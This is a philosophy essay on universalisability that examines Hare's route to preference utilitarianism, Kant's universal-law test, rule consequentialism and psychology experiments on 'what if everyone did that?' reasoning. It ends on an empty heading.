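
This answer to the fanatic depends on a larger argument, which Hare thought led from the logic of "ought" to a form of utilitarianism:

1. To judge that an act ought to be done is to prescribe it.
2. The prescription covers every possible situation with the same universal features, whoever is in which position. What each person wants is one of those features, so it stays with the position when people change places.
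3. If I fully know what it is like to be a certain person in a certain situation, I now have a preference, as strong as that person's, about what should happen to me if I were in it.
4. So if I know everyone's situation, I have acquired a preference to match each of theirs, and the conflict between people has become a conflict among my own preferences.
5. A rational person resolves a conflict among her own preferences by letting the strongest side win.
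6. So the act that I can prescribe universally is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, counted by strength.

The conclusion is preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that most satisfies people's preferences overall. If vᵢ(a) is the strength of person i's preference for act a, negative if the person opposes it, we should choose the act with the highest total vᵢ(a) across all people.

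The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Hare illustrates it in a reply to J. L. Mackie in Frey's collection *Utility and Rights* (1984). His example is a person burning at the stake. Anyone who fully grasps what that person is suffering, he argues, must have an equally strong wish not to suffer it in the same situation. His example for premise 5, which Gale quotes, is more ordinary. A driver can park only by moving someone else's bicycle, and the cyclist would rather he left it alone. The driver imagines being the cyclist and so acquires a second desire, that nobody should move the bicycle if it were his. He ought to move it because his desire to park is stronger, though he ought to have left it alone if the cyclist had cared more.

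Now let us put invented numbers on the debt. Prison would cost A 10 units, and the repayment would be worth 4 units to B. When B imagines A's position, he acquires a preference of strength 10 against prison, to set against his own preference of strength 4 for the money. But suppose A had borrowed from three people, each of whom would gain 4 units if he went to prison:

- One creditor: 4 − 10 = −6, so the creditor ought not to imprison A.
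- Three creditors: 4 + 4 + 4 − 10 = +2, so they ought to imprison him.

The verdict has reversed, although prison is as bad for A as it was before. If any one of the three compared her own position with A's, she would still find that 10 outweighs 4.

In Hare's 1963 example, the creditor only has to ask whether he could accept the principle in the place of A, the debtor, and he could not, however many creditors there were. Ring (1993), in *Towards an Adequate Theory of Universalizability*, describes a test of this kind, on which a rule fails if there is a single case that I could not will. Such a test gives everyone a veto. If prison is ruled out because the debtor could not accept it, then leaving the debt unpaid may be ruled out too, because a creditor facing ruin could not accept that. Hare therefore had good reason to look for a way of weighing one position against another, and taking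 a sum is a simple way to do so.

The sum has an awkward consequence for Hare's answer to the fanatic, because enough people with mild preferences could win the count even though a lone fanatic loses it. Suppose A has one creditor, but forty strangers in the town dislike debtors, and each has a preference of strength ½ that A should go to prison. Together they add 20 units, which makes the total 24 to 10 in favour of prison. Philosophers call such preferences external, because they concern other people's lives rather than the holder's own. Hare considered leaving some of these out, but he still believed that "a full account of the matter would assign weight to all preferences".

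### Nobody receives the total

With three creditors, imprisonment leaves each creditor 4 units better off and A 10 units worse off. This produces a surplus of 2 units, but the surplus is not a net gain to any one person. If one woman had to live through all four positions in turn, she might sensibly accept 10 units of misery for 12 of satisfaction, because she would experience the satisfaction too, whereas A would not. This is the point behind the American philosopher John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

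Hare found the complaint baffling and asked what utilitarian had ever denied that people are distinct. Mackie put it more carefully in his essay in Frey's collection. He granted for the sake of argument that we should choose as though we were going to be everyone. But he asked why we should then combine everyone's preferences, when we could treat people as separate and want each of the people we might be to have "a fair go". We might then give each person some basic rights and, where these conflict, look for a compromise that does not infringe one person's rights more than another's.

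Mackie did not work this out in numbers, but a simple rule in the same spirit would be to minimise the largest loss that any one person bears. Prison costs A 10 units, and letting him off costs each creditor only 4, so A stays free whether he has three creditors or three hundred. Gale points to a related principle, Rawls's maximin, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. All these rules consider everybody, and none of them mentions anyone by name. (They are not obviously better than Hare's. If three hundred small savers stood to lose 9 units each, a rule that let A keep their money to spare him a loss of 10 would be hard to defend.)

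Hare replied that "amalgamate" was Mackie's word, not his. He asks us to imagine ourselves in people's positions one at a time, like a judge who hears each party before deciding, and he thinks equal concern just means giving equal weight to equal interests. Mackie had also compared the different people we imagine being with the stages of a single life. A young woman planning her future might refuse to let any long stretch of it be miserable, however delightful the rest, and surely she has less reason to worry about the boundary between her thirties and forties than we have to worry about the boundaries between people. Hare answered that if she is prudent, her refusal only shows that the delights do not compensate her for the misery, so she is still deciding by adding up the good and the bad.

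This is a fair answer about one life, because the woman herself decides what the misery is worth to her, but it does not apply to the debtor's case. Someone who refuses to imprison A for the sake of three creditors can accept the figures of 10 and 4, which already measure how much each person minds, and still deny that a gain to one person makes up for a loss to another. Hare can disagree with this view, but he has not shown that it is inconsistent.

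Hare also answered people who find the results of such sums shocking by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. In daily life, he argued, we should follow simple, firm principles, including principles about rights. We should weigh preferences only at the *critical* level, where we choose those principles. He tested this on a case in which Tom has a consuming desire for Ann, who has only a slight preference to refuse him that day. Weighing just their two preferences would favour Tom. But Hare held that Ann has a right to refuse and that the law should protect it, because general acceptance of principles like this one best serves everyone's interests, counted equally.

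Mackie agreed that Hare's two levels of moral thinking answer most of the stock objections to utilitarianism. They would probably also rule out debtors' prisons, which have a poor record of getting debts paid. But the reason Hare gives is still open to objection, because most people think that Ann's refusal settles the matter whatever the totals across society are.

### Mackie's three stages

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie divided universalising into three stages. In the first, we ignore who is who, so that nobody gets special treatment just for being himself. In the second, we imagine ourselves in the other person's place. In the third, we also take on the other person's tastes and ideals.

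A wealthy creditor who never borrows and despises people who do can easily ignore who is who, because his principle, "Defaulters ought to go to prison", names nobody. If we ask him to take the place of a debtor, A, he has to picture himself poor and unable to pay, but he keeps his own character and may well conclude that he would deserve prison. He has to consider A's dread of confinement, and perhaps A's belief that the rich should forgive the debts of the poor, only when he also takes on A's tastes and ideals.

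Hare's argument for utilitarianism needs all three stages. Mackie wrote in Frey's collection that our ordinary moral concepts may well involve only the demand to ignore who is who, or perhaps also the demand to take the other's place. Ordinary speech seems to support this. If the wealthy creditor says that defaulters ought to go to prison whatever any of them feels about it, and that he ought to go too if he defaulted, we may think him harsh, but we understand him and recognise his view as a moral one. Hare's linguistic evidence is that judging two exactly similar people differently sounds like a misuse of "ought", which supports only the demand to ignore who is who.

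Hare replied that he used only one kind of universalisation. A principle about debtors already covers the imaginary case in which the creditor has A's temperament, so Hare's argument needs no further stage to reach it. This is right, but the creditor can apply the principle to that case without giving any weight to what the person in it wants, and so can prescribe prison there too. If he has to give A's wishes some weight, that is because of premise 3, not the demand to judge like cases alike.

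### "I might be Napoleon"

Premise 3 requires us to consider what should happen to us if we *were* somebody else. Hare thought this made sense because "I" does not imply any particular character, body or history. He even allowed that I might be a stove or a mountain, although I would have no reason to care what happened to me if I were.

Zeno Vendler accepted that the word "I" may work in something like this way, but he thought that Hare needed a stranger claim about the world, namely that each of us contains a bare subject which could have had any life at all. Hare avoided committing himself to such a subject in his reply, but he still held that "I might be Napoleon" is true, and that a world in which he was Napoleon would differ from this one, though not in any of its universal features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he could have settled for something more ordinary.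 I can imagine *being* Napoleon, in the sense of imagining what it was like to be him, without supposing that I could have been him. That may give me mixed feelings about Waterloo, but it would not logically commit me to anything.

Even if I might have been Napoleon, it is not clear why I must now want him to win. Hare answered that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so that in supposing I am Napoleon, I already prescribe that, other things being equal, he should get what he wants in the supposed situation. If I identified with him completely, I could never prescribe his defeat. The same would be true of Wellington, so everyone would again have a veto. Hare therefore needs me to identify with Napoleon just enough to give his wishes the same weight as everybody else's. But that equal weight is what he wanted to prove, and it is hard to believe that it follows from the meaning of "I".

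A person can also know what a desire is like without wanting it satisfied. A recovering gambler who asks the casino to bar him knows how badly he will want to go in, and he wants the staff to turn him away. Hare could say that the gambler gives his future craving some weight, but that his other preferences, such as keeping his house, outweigh it. But the gambler may equally say that the craving deserves no weight at all. He could be wrong about that and still know what the craving feels like.

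### Reversing roles with strangers

Most questions of law or policy affect a great many people who are strangers to whoever is deciding. The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued in the 1980s that moral theories built on role reversal tend to take the standpoint of what she called the generalised other, a bearer of the same rights and duties as everyone else. They leave out the concrete other, who has her own history, attachments and needs. If I imagine a stranger only as a rational person like me, I have not changed places with anyone. Benhabib wanted to keep universal principles, but she thought that we learn about other people's situations by letting them tell us.

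Her main targets were Rawls and the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. The objection does not apply to Hare in quite the same way, because he includes every particular of the other person's desires. His difficulty is that nobody could know them all. Mackie argued that a choice of moral principles affects indefinitely many people, some of them not yet born, and that no human being can know what it is like to be each of them. Only God could occupy Hare's point of view, so Mackie suggested that critical thinking should instead be real negotiation between groups that keep their own interests and ideals.

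Hare agreed that only a perfect being, whom he called an archangel, could do critical thinking perfectly. But he thought people have to do it somehow, since they cannot use their intuitions to justify their intuitions. He did not reject discussion, but he asked what the parties should do once they have all stated their claims. Unless they want the strongest side to win, they need a rule. His was to look for something they could all accept for universal application, whichever role each of them had. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks discussion is enough, but it gives less support to Hare's own conclusion, because people who have listened carefully to one another could accept Mackie's rights as readily as a sum of preferences. And if they have misjudged what a stranger wants, the stranger is the person most likely to notice.

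Mackie also doubted whether anyone could *feel* equally for everybody. Hare's former student Peter Singer had tried to answer this doubt in *The Expanding Circle*. He argued that altruism began among kin and in small groups whose members helped one another, but that once people can reason, they find it arbitrary to stop at the edge of the group. He compared this to arithmetic, which began with counting and went on to negative numbers, fractions and much else that our ancestors had no use for. Mackie replied that ordinary morality rests largely on reciprocity, so caring equally about everyone would require a different kind of concern, whereas Singer had described only a wider range of the same kind. He also remarked that giving blood, one of Singer's examples, takes comparatively little sacrifice. Mackie seems right that reasoning does not *force* people to make this change, though some clearly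 do.

### Where impartial concern comes in

Gale accepts for the sake of argument that moral judgements are universalisable and prescriptive, but denies that utilitarianism follows. She points out that a universalisable judgement can give one person's interests more weight than another's, as long as it does so in every relevantly similar case. Her evidence is Hare's own fanatic, whose prescription Hare called universal even though it gives the victim's wishes almost no weight. Hare could answer that he made this concession in 1963 and had a tighter argument by 1981. But that argument adds the claim about what using the word "I" commits us to, so it does not support the earlier idea that equal consideration follows from universalisability alone.

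Consistency, then, requires B to judge C's treatment of him as he judges his own treatment of A, and to stand by his principle in imaginary cases as well as real ones. If moral judgements are prescriptive, he must also be ready to want what the principle implies for him. But he could do all this without caring what A wants. Hare introduces impartial concern when he has B adopt A's preferences at full strength. He gives that concern a particular form when he adds the preferences up, since maximin and Mackie's rights would also be impartial.

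According to Ring, David Wiggins went further and concluded that universalisability cannot be the basis of a workable ethical theory, because he thought Hare's theory was a reasonable attempt to give Kant's test some content but failed. Ring agrees with him about Hare, because she thinks Hare's theory conflicts with several basic requirements on any moral theory, but she defends Kant. Wiggins may well be right that universalisability cannot be a foundation, but it can still be a useful test. B may still discover by changing places with A that he does not believe what he said about debtors.

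Hare had a second defence. If ordinary moral words do not have the logic he described, we could adopt an artificial language that does, and he thought we would be better off if we did. Even parents who cared only about their child's own interests would bring the child up to think morally, because "the easiest way of seeming to be upright is to be upright". Mackie asked about parents in a slave-owning aristocracy. They would want their son to be honest, brave and no doubt reasonably kind to his slaves, but they would hardly teach him to give the slaves' preferences equal weight, since he might then try to free them. Hare answered that where reform is a real possibility, the society is probably already unstable, so even the masters would do well to work for a more equal one. That may be true of some slave societies near their end, but it does not help slaves whose masters are secure.

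Singer (1990), in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, grants Mackie that analysing the meanings of words cannot compel anyone to become a utilitarian. But he argues that Hare can still reach his conclusion by adding some of Mackie's own arguments to the analysis. If so, the case for utilitarianism depends on those arguments, and a creditor who rejects them has not misused the word "ought".

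## Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Hare's creditor imagines a single arrest in which he is the prisoner. Under a universal practice test, he would instead consider what would happen if everyone acted as he does. Kant's formula of universal law is the most famous test of this kind.

### Kant's procedure

Philosophers usually set out the formula as a procedure with four steps:

1. State your maxim, including the circumstances and your purpose.
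2. Imagine the maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances who has that purpose acts on it.
3. Ask whether you can even conceive of that world while acting on the maxim in it yourself. If you cannot, there is a *contradiction in conception*, and acting on the maxim breaks a strict duty.
4. If you can conceive of it, ask whether you could will it. If you could not, there is a *contradiction in the will*, and acting on the maxim breaks a wider duty, one that leaves you some choice about when and how much to do.

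In Kant's best-known example, a man who needs money considers borrowing it on a promise to repay that he knows he cannot keep. If everyone in need did this, Kant says, nobody would believe such promises, and lenders would only laugh at them. The man's plan would then fail, because it needs a lender who believes him.

Kant's other example is a prosperous man who sees people struggling and decides not to help them. His maxim passes step 3. Kant admits that the human race could survive under such a law, perhaps better than it does when people talk warmly about sympathy and then cheat one another. But the maxim fails at step 4, because the man may one day need help himself, and he would have willed a world in which nobody gives it.

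This looks rather like an appeal to self-interest, and Sidgwick pointed out that a strong man might judge that he had more to gain than to lose from general selfishness. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, sketches a better argument. Perhaps some purposes are essential to having a will, such as being able to pursue one's ends effectively and to take up new ones. If nobody can secure these without other people's cooperation, the strong man is committed to wanting help to be available, however much he expects to gain from general selfishness. But she leaves open which purposes are essential and how anyone could show it, so step 4 is less well supported than step 3.

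### Hegel's objection

John Stuart Mill complained that Kant had failed "almost grotesquely" to find any contradiction in the universal adoption of immoral rules, and had shown only that nobody would choose the results. G. W. F. Hegel had made a sharper objection in 1803. Kant had argued that if everyone kept money deposited with them, there would be no deposits. Hegel replied that a world without deposits contains no contradiction. The same is true of a world without promises or property. Kant finds a contradiction only because he assumes that there ought to be property, and Hegel thought the interesting question was why there should be.

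Korsgaard answers that the contradiction lies between the world without deposits and the man's plan to make use of a deposit, not within that world itself. She distinguishes three ways to understand the contradiction. On the *logical* reading, the act becomes inconceivable once everyone does it. On the *teleological* reading, the maxim could not be a law in a system where instincts and actions serve natural purposes. On the *practical* reading, which she defends, the act would no longer achieve the agent's own purpose.

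The practical reading relies on Kant's view that anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means, so far as he is rational. The false promiser wills to get money by making a promise. When he wills his maxim as a law, he also wills a world in which such promises get nobody any money. He therefore wills both that his method should work and that it should not. Kant does not need to assume that everyone wants there to be promises, because the false promiser himself wants them in order to get his money.

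The same reading deals with the opposite objection, which F. H. Bradley made popular, that the test forbids too much. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor people left to help, so the test seems to forbid helping them. But someone who helps the poor wants to relieve their poverty, and that aim would be achieved if no one were poor.

Scholars disagree about whether Kant had this in mind. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, thinks the usual summaries of the formula neglect its requirement to will the maxim and the law at the same time. Korsgaard grants that Kant's language supports all three readings, and bases her argument mainly on how well each works.

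Violence is the hardest case for the logical reading. Promising would die out if everyone abused it, but killing would remain possible however many people did it. Korsgaard imagines a maxim of killing babies who cry more than average at night, in order to get some sleep. A world where parents do this is conceivable. On the practical reading, we can at least ask whether killing would still serve its purpose. Suppose a man plans to murder the leading candidate for a job he wants. If murder were the standard way of getting jobs, whoever wanted his job next would murder him. His plan would defeat itself, because he wants to keep the job as well as get it.

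This argument works only where the killer wants something lasting. Korsgaard concedes that it does not cover killing for revenge, since the avenger wants his enemy dead and would get that even if everyone took revenge. It also does not cover suicide if the person's purpose is release from misery. It does not clearly cover her example of killing crying babies either, because the parents would sleep just as well if all their neighbours did the same. She thinks Kant's test is designed for a more ordinary kind of wrongdoing, in which people take advantage of rules they rely on others to keep.

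Hegel's question still arises on the practical reading. Someone might make false promises in order to destroy trust in promises, or steal in the hope of ending private property. If everyone did the same, that person would get what they wanted. The practical reading therefore rules out exploiting an institution but not trying to abolish it, and whether someone is right to want it abolished depends on whether the institution is worth having.

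Some harmless acts also fail the test. A woman swims at six in the morning because the pool is empty then. If everyone who wanted an empty pool came at six, it would be full, so her method works only because most people do something else. The same is true of the false promise, yet she harms nobody. The natural reply is that her real maxim is to swim when the pool is quiet, and that she would change her hours if six became popular. This seems right, but it means the verdict depends on how we describe her action.

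### Which acts count as the same

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) makes this dependence unusually clear by writing out the practical reading in formal logic, in a system intended for software that can reason about right and wrong. In its example, an agent called Karli wants money to travel and considers making a false promise to Jan. She has to will both the universal law and her own maxim in the same world, then check whether they produce a contradiction.

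Before she can do any of this, somebody has to decide what the universal law is. It can hardly be that everyone makes a false promise to Jan, at the same time and in the same place. Olson's rule is to replace Karli with "every agent" and Jan with "some agent", and to keep the type of act and the purpose as they are:

- ∀x (x wills that x has travel money → ∃y (x makes a false promise to y))

In words, everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody. Olson then adds three facts about the world: somebody else also wants to travel, a promise to repay gets money only if the other person believes it, and nobody believes such promises if anyone makes false ones. So Karli's promise would not get her the money. But in adopting her maxim she assumed that it would, so she has contradicted herself.

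The proof is valid, but the last of these facts is much too strong, since it implies that a single liar destroys all trust. Karli's own lie would then defeat her plan, and the contradiction would appear before she universalised her maxim. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures and suggests that a better system would need quantifiers such as "few" and "most". But if trust breaks down only when many people lie, it matters how many people the maxim covers. "When I need money, I will make a false promise" covers a great many, but lenders would go on lending if everyone adopted "When I need the fare to my sister's wedding and the lender is about to emigrate, I will make a false promise", because hardly anyone is ever in that situation.

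The rule for replacing names does not help with this, because it takes the maxim as given. In a more alarming example from Olson, Karli kills Jan. It is also true that she destroys a collection of cells, and her maxim may pass under that description. To stop people from tailoring their maxims, Olson leaves out circumstances altogether. This removes many of the rigged descriptions that troubled Hare's critics, but it also removes legitimate conditions such as "when a life is at stake".

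The duty to help shows that a small change in a maxim's wording can determine whether it passes the test. Olson proves that Karli may not adopt the maxim of helping nobody in order to have more leisure. Everyone needs some help to stay alive, and Karli cannot will anything unless she is alive. But the proof establishes only that she must help someone at some point. If everyone adopted the maxim of helping only their own family, people could probably survive on their relatives' help, so Karli would pass with that maxim. Kant's prosperous man could presumably pass in the same way.

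Onora O'Neill and the philosopher Barbara Herman, both of whom Olson cites, have argued that choosing the right description of an act probably takes moral judgement. If so, people need some moral judgement before they can apply the test properly. They must already know, for example, that it matters whether a person is lying and does not matter that the lender is about to emigrate. The test cannot teach them this, but once they know it, they can use the test to check whether they are making exceptions of themselves.

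### Counting the consequences

Marcus G. Singer's *generalisation argument* is that if the consequences of everyone's doing something would be undesirable, nobody ought to do it without a special reason. The test depends on those consequences, not on finding a contradiction. It applies easily to revenge, whatever the avenger wants.

Taken literally, the argument would make it wrong to be a dentist, since if everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food. Singer answered that the argument does not apply where it would also be undesirable if *nobody* did the thing. Another answer is to ask what would happen if everyone felt *free* to do it. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and most people prefer to do something else.

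A more serious difficulty is the step from "everyone" to "nobody". Suppose a short cut across a lawn does no damage if two or three people use it, but the grass dies if two hundred do. It would be bad if they all crossed, so they ought not all to cross, but it does not follow that any particular person ought not to. In the notation used earlier, the generalisation argument starts from a fact about C(∀x Mx), everyone's acts taken together, and draws a conclusion about Mx for each x. Singer relied on his principle that what is right for one person is right for anyone similar, but a rule that lets each person cross on one day of the year would also satisfy that principle.

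Rule consequentialists can recommend a rule like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defines the full version of the theory as one that selects rules solely by how good their consequences are, and then judges which acts are wrong by those rules. George Berkeley, arguably the first rule consequentialist, wrote in 1712 that we should choose the rule for the good of mankind but let the rule itself shape our practice. Rule consequentialists compare many possible rules, whereas Singer compares everyone doing something with no one doing it. They can also consider how hard a rule is to teach. A rota for the lawn might be ideal in theory, but "Keep off the grass" could still be the better rule because people would forget which day was theirs.

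Mill thought that Kant's test came down to something like asking whether the consequences would be good if everyone did the same. Korsgaard objects that this reading would make Kant's larger argument circular. Kant wanted to show that a rational person must be moral, so he could not begin by assuming that a rational person cares whether the consequences are good for everyone. Rule consequentialists are not trying to show that a rational person must be moral, so they can simply say that consequences matter.

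### When other people do not comply

Suppose a man in a violent region resolves never to use force, even to protect his neighbours from raiders. If everyone did the same, there would be no raiders, but as things are, his neighbours may die. Singer's argument gives him no reason to reconsider, because universal pacifism would have no bad consequences. Nor does Kant's procedure, if the man's purpose is to live in peace. Rule consequentialism may even require him to be a pacifist if it assumes that everyone will follow the chosen rules, since teaching people to fight would be a waste in a world without violence. He might be right to be a pacifist, but surely not because the world would be peaceful if everyone agreed with him.

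Driving on the left in France passes the same tests, because if everyone did it the roads would be as safe as they are now. A defender of Kant could reply that someone who drives on the left to get home safely has chosen a foolish means, which prudence is enough to condemn. Someone who does it for the thrill of facing the traffic fails at step 3, because there would be no thrill if everyone joined him. But neither reply is based on the danger to people in oncoming cars.

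The obvious repair is to let the maxim refer to what other people do. "Drive on the side that others use" and "Use force only against attackers" both pass when everyone follows them, and they are also good policies when many people don't. But if maxims can refer to other people's behaviour, then "Cross the lawn if hardly anyone else is going to" is also allowed, and "What if everyone did that?" no longer counts against the free riders it was meant for. David Lyons argued in 1965 that if the description of an act includes everything that affects its consequences, including other people's behaviour, the question gives the same answers as asking about the consequences of the single act. We could perhaps allow a maxim to refer to other people's aggression but not to their self-restraint, because nobody can free-ride on aggression. But to apply this rule we must already know who is behaving badly,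 which the test was supposed to help us find out.

Rule consequentialists can also change how many people they imagine accepting the rules. *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* explains that this number matters because a theory concerned with consequences could hardly recommend a code that looked ideal but that nobody would ever accept. Ridge (2006), in *Introducing Variable-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, presents the choice of number as a dilemma: the theory is utopian if we assume that everyone accepts the rules, but any lower figure looks arbitrary.

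Brad Hooker, the best-known recent defender of rule consequentialism, holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code that would have the greatest expected value if 90 per cent of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, explain the 90 per cent figure as a compromise. It should be high enough that the rules are still rules for a whole society, and low enough that the problems caused by people who reject them cannot be ignored.

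Hooker's assumption of 90 per cent acceptance deals with the pacifist fairly well, because if a tenth of the population may be raiders, the best code will probably let people defend one another. His theory can also deal with which side of the road to drive on. "Drive on the left" and "Drive on the right" would be about equally good at 90 per cent acceptance, and Hooker breaks ties by choosing the code closest to conventional morality, which in France means driving on the right. If driving on the left turned out to be slightly safer, the best code would require it even in France. But Hooker's code also contains a rule that we should prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules, and a French driver could appeal to that rule to stay on the right.

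Ridge asks why the figure should be 90 per cent and not 75 or 99. He also argues that rules chosen for 90 per cent acceptance may be bad for a society where far fewer people accept them. If nearly everyone already has good moral views, trying to convert the rest seems arrogant, so the code would forbid it. But if only 60 per cent have good views, trying to convert the others may be a duty. Hooker and Fletcher reply that Hooker's code already requires people to do good for others, up to some limit of self-sacrifice, and that this covers moral persuasion where it would help. The reply works for this example, but it depends on using a very general rule about doing good to adjust all the others.

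Ridge's own proposal is to average over every level of acceptance. If V(r) is the expected value of a code when a proportion r of people accept it, we should choose the code with the highest average V(r) as r runs from nobody to everybody. No single figure then needs a defence. Hooker and Fletcher object that one freak result can distort the average, and give this example:

| Share of people who accept the code | Value of code A | Value of code B |
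|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 323 |
| 50% | 100 | −10 |
| 1% | 100 | −10 |
| Average | 100 | 101 |

Code B wins, although it is worse than code A unless everyone accepts it. This is a problem, but it is more extreme in Hooker's version. A code that was excellent at 90 per cent acceptance and disastrous at every other level would win, because the other levels do not count.

They also object that Ridge's method needs hundreds of calculations to compare even three codes, and that it would probably lead to very demanding rules about helping strangers. If hardly anyone else gives, his rule might require those who do to give enormous amounts. Ridge could answer the first objection by saying that we can often see without calculating that one code is better at almost every level. The second objection is harder to assess. Many people do think that a bystander has to do more when others walk away, though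 perhaps not without limit.

Ridge's version seems to handle the pacifist and the driver better, because it requires a code to do reasonably well whatever other people do, which favours rules that take their behaviour into account. But giving every level of acceptance equal weight is also a choice that needs a reason. And neither version explains why someone who knows how many people actually accept a rule should be guided by how it would do at some other level of acceptance.

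### The fishing hook

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether people *should* ask what would happen if everyone did the same. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether they do. It focused on what the researchers call threshold problems, such as the lawn, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. Someone who considers only the actual consequences of one such act will find nothing wrong with it, but someone who universalises may object.

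Their model gives the probability that someone will judge an act acceptable:

- P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

U(n) is how well things go overall if n people do the act, and nᵢ is the number of *interested parties*, meaning everyone who would do it if they felt morally free to. So the model compares a world in which nobody does the act with one in which everybody who wants to does it. If the second world is much worse, the exponent is large and the probability is close to zero. τ sets how strongly people respond to the difference between the two worlds, and β sets which way they lean when it is small.

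In the main experiment, participants read about twenty holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook lets each of them catch far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad will happen, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer. One of the holidaymakers, John, wants to use the hook. In one version none of the others is interested, while in the other they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish. In both versions John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so his using it will do no harm.

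When nobody else was interested in using the hook, 76 per cent of participants thought it acceptable for John to use it, compared with only 44 per cent when everyone was interested. The actual consequences were the same in both cases, so a concern for consequences alone does not explain the difference.

In the second version, the others give up fish they would like to have, and John profits from their restraint. Participants may have objected to that without imagining any collapse. When Levine and colleagues asked a separate group why John's act was wrong, 86 per cent accepted the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it, but 56 per cent also accepted that it was unfair.

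A further experiment helps to separate these explanations. All the holidaymakers would be interested in using the hook but are committed to traditional fishing, and they do not know about any threshold. In one version the fish population would collapse if more than five people used the hook, and in the other it would be fine however many people used it. John's act was acceptable to 93 per cent of participants when there was no threshold and to 51 per cent when there was one. The other holidaymakers hold back for the same reason in both versions, so participants cannot simply have been applying the local norm.

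In a repeated-measures study, each person judged John's act six times, with the number of interested people ranging from none to nineteen. Of these participants, 55 per cent always found the act acceptable, 18 per cent never did, and only 27 per cent changed their answers. In this last group, approval dropped most sharply around the threshold, wherever the researchers had put it, which is good evidence that these people were universalising. But the researchers fitted their model to this group alone, so its close fit does not show that most people think this way. They also excluded half of the 700 recruits for failing control questions. Some exclusions were necessary, since the results mean little if participants do not believe that John will be the only one to use the hook, but people who can accept such an artificial premise may not be typical.

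### Why the tour boat matters

John wants to use the hook to catch more fish. If everyone used it, there would be no fish, which would defeat his purpose, so on Korsgaard's reading Kant would forbid him to use it. Losing the fish would also be bad for everyone on the lake. The fishing story therefore cannot show whether participants object because John's purpose would be defeated or because everyone would be harmed.

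To find out, Levine and colleagues made John the operator of a motorised tour boat. A new motor oil would increase both his profits and the fishermen's. If too many people use the oil, the fish will die. But tourists will still pay for boat trips, so John's plan would work just as well if everyone adopted it. When the researchers asked another group, 90 per cent said that John would be no less likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the oil.

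If people judged as Korsgaard's Kant does, they should have accepted John's act whether or not the fishermen were interested in the oil. But about 71 per cent accepted it when the fishermen were not interested, and about 42 per cent when they were. The difference was much the same as in the fishing story. Participants apparently cared about what would happen to everyone who used the lake. That concern is closer to Singer or to rule consequentialism than to a search for contradictions.

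This counts against only one part of Kant's procedure. A Kantian could say that John's maxim fails at step 4, perhaps because he cannot will a world in which people ruin one another's livelihoods whenever they profit from it. But that argument requires a purpose that John has simply because he has a will, and the death of the fish does not obviously frustrate such a purpose. The experiment also does not show whether participants were adding up everyone's welfare or asking which rule everyone would agree to, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge.

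### Children, queues and bargains

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that this kind of reasoning appears only in adults, and usually only after philosophical training. Levine and colleagues tested children aged four to eleven with a story about Jimmy, who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were less likely to say this was okay if all the other children in the story wanted a stone too, even though none of them would take one. The researchers found no sign that the effect grew with age, but it was small. Of the children who heard both kinds of story, 79 per cent gave the same answer each time, 14 per cent changed their answer in the predicted direction and 6 per cent changed it in the opposite direction.

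Participants in these experiments read in the story what would happen if everyone joined in. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (2023), Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made people work it out for themselves. They showed 49 participants short videos of eight figures queuing for water on 39 different maps. In each video one figure leaves the queue and heads straight for the water, and participants judged whether this was acceptable. The researchers also simulated what would happen if all eight did the same. On some maps everyone would get water sooner, and on others they would block one another's way.

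On one map, the queue-jumper takes a narrow path, which leaves the group as a whole slightly better off and does very little harm to anyone. Participants still judged the act wrong, perhaps because, in the simulation, the path jams if everyone tries it. Across all the maps, a statistical model that included universalisability, welfare, inequality and two measures of harm predicted the average judgements with a correlation of 0.89. Without universalisability, the correlation was 0.84. Including universalisability therefore improves the prediction, but the actual consequences of queue-jumping predict most of the variation in the judgements.

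Kwon and colleagues found that universalisability helped to predict the judgements of 64 per cent of participants. This is far more than the 27 per cent whose answers varied in the fishing study, but the two figures measure different things, and queues are more familiar than fictional fishing hooks. A version of the model that counted harm to individuals in the imagined world did almost as well as one that counted total welfare, so this experiment does not show either what people look for when they universalise.

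Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, reviews this research and a further study by Edmond Awad and colleagues of queues at a deli, an airport and a single-occupancy bathroom. Awad and colleagues asked people how things would go if a particular kind of queue-jumping were always allowed. Of all their questions, this one had the strongest link with whether people found the act acceptable. Le Pargneux treats universalising as a way of working out what everyone could agree to. This is plausible, though a rule consequentialist could explain the same answers.

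The economists Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, apply a similar idea to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Each player in their model gives weight κ to what he would earn if the other player used the same strategy, and weight 1 − κ to what he actually earns. He may also dislike getting less than the other player, which the economists call spite.

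In this model, only people with some spite turn down a positive offer, however much they universalise. But among mildly spiteful people, those who universalise more turn down larger offers, partly because they give less weight to the money offered, so a slight dislike of getting less than the other person is enough to make them refuse. This result comes from a model, though the economists also use experimental data to estimate how different types of people would behave. It suggests that universalising need not make people kinder, because its effects depend on what else they care about.

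### From how people judge to how they should

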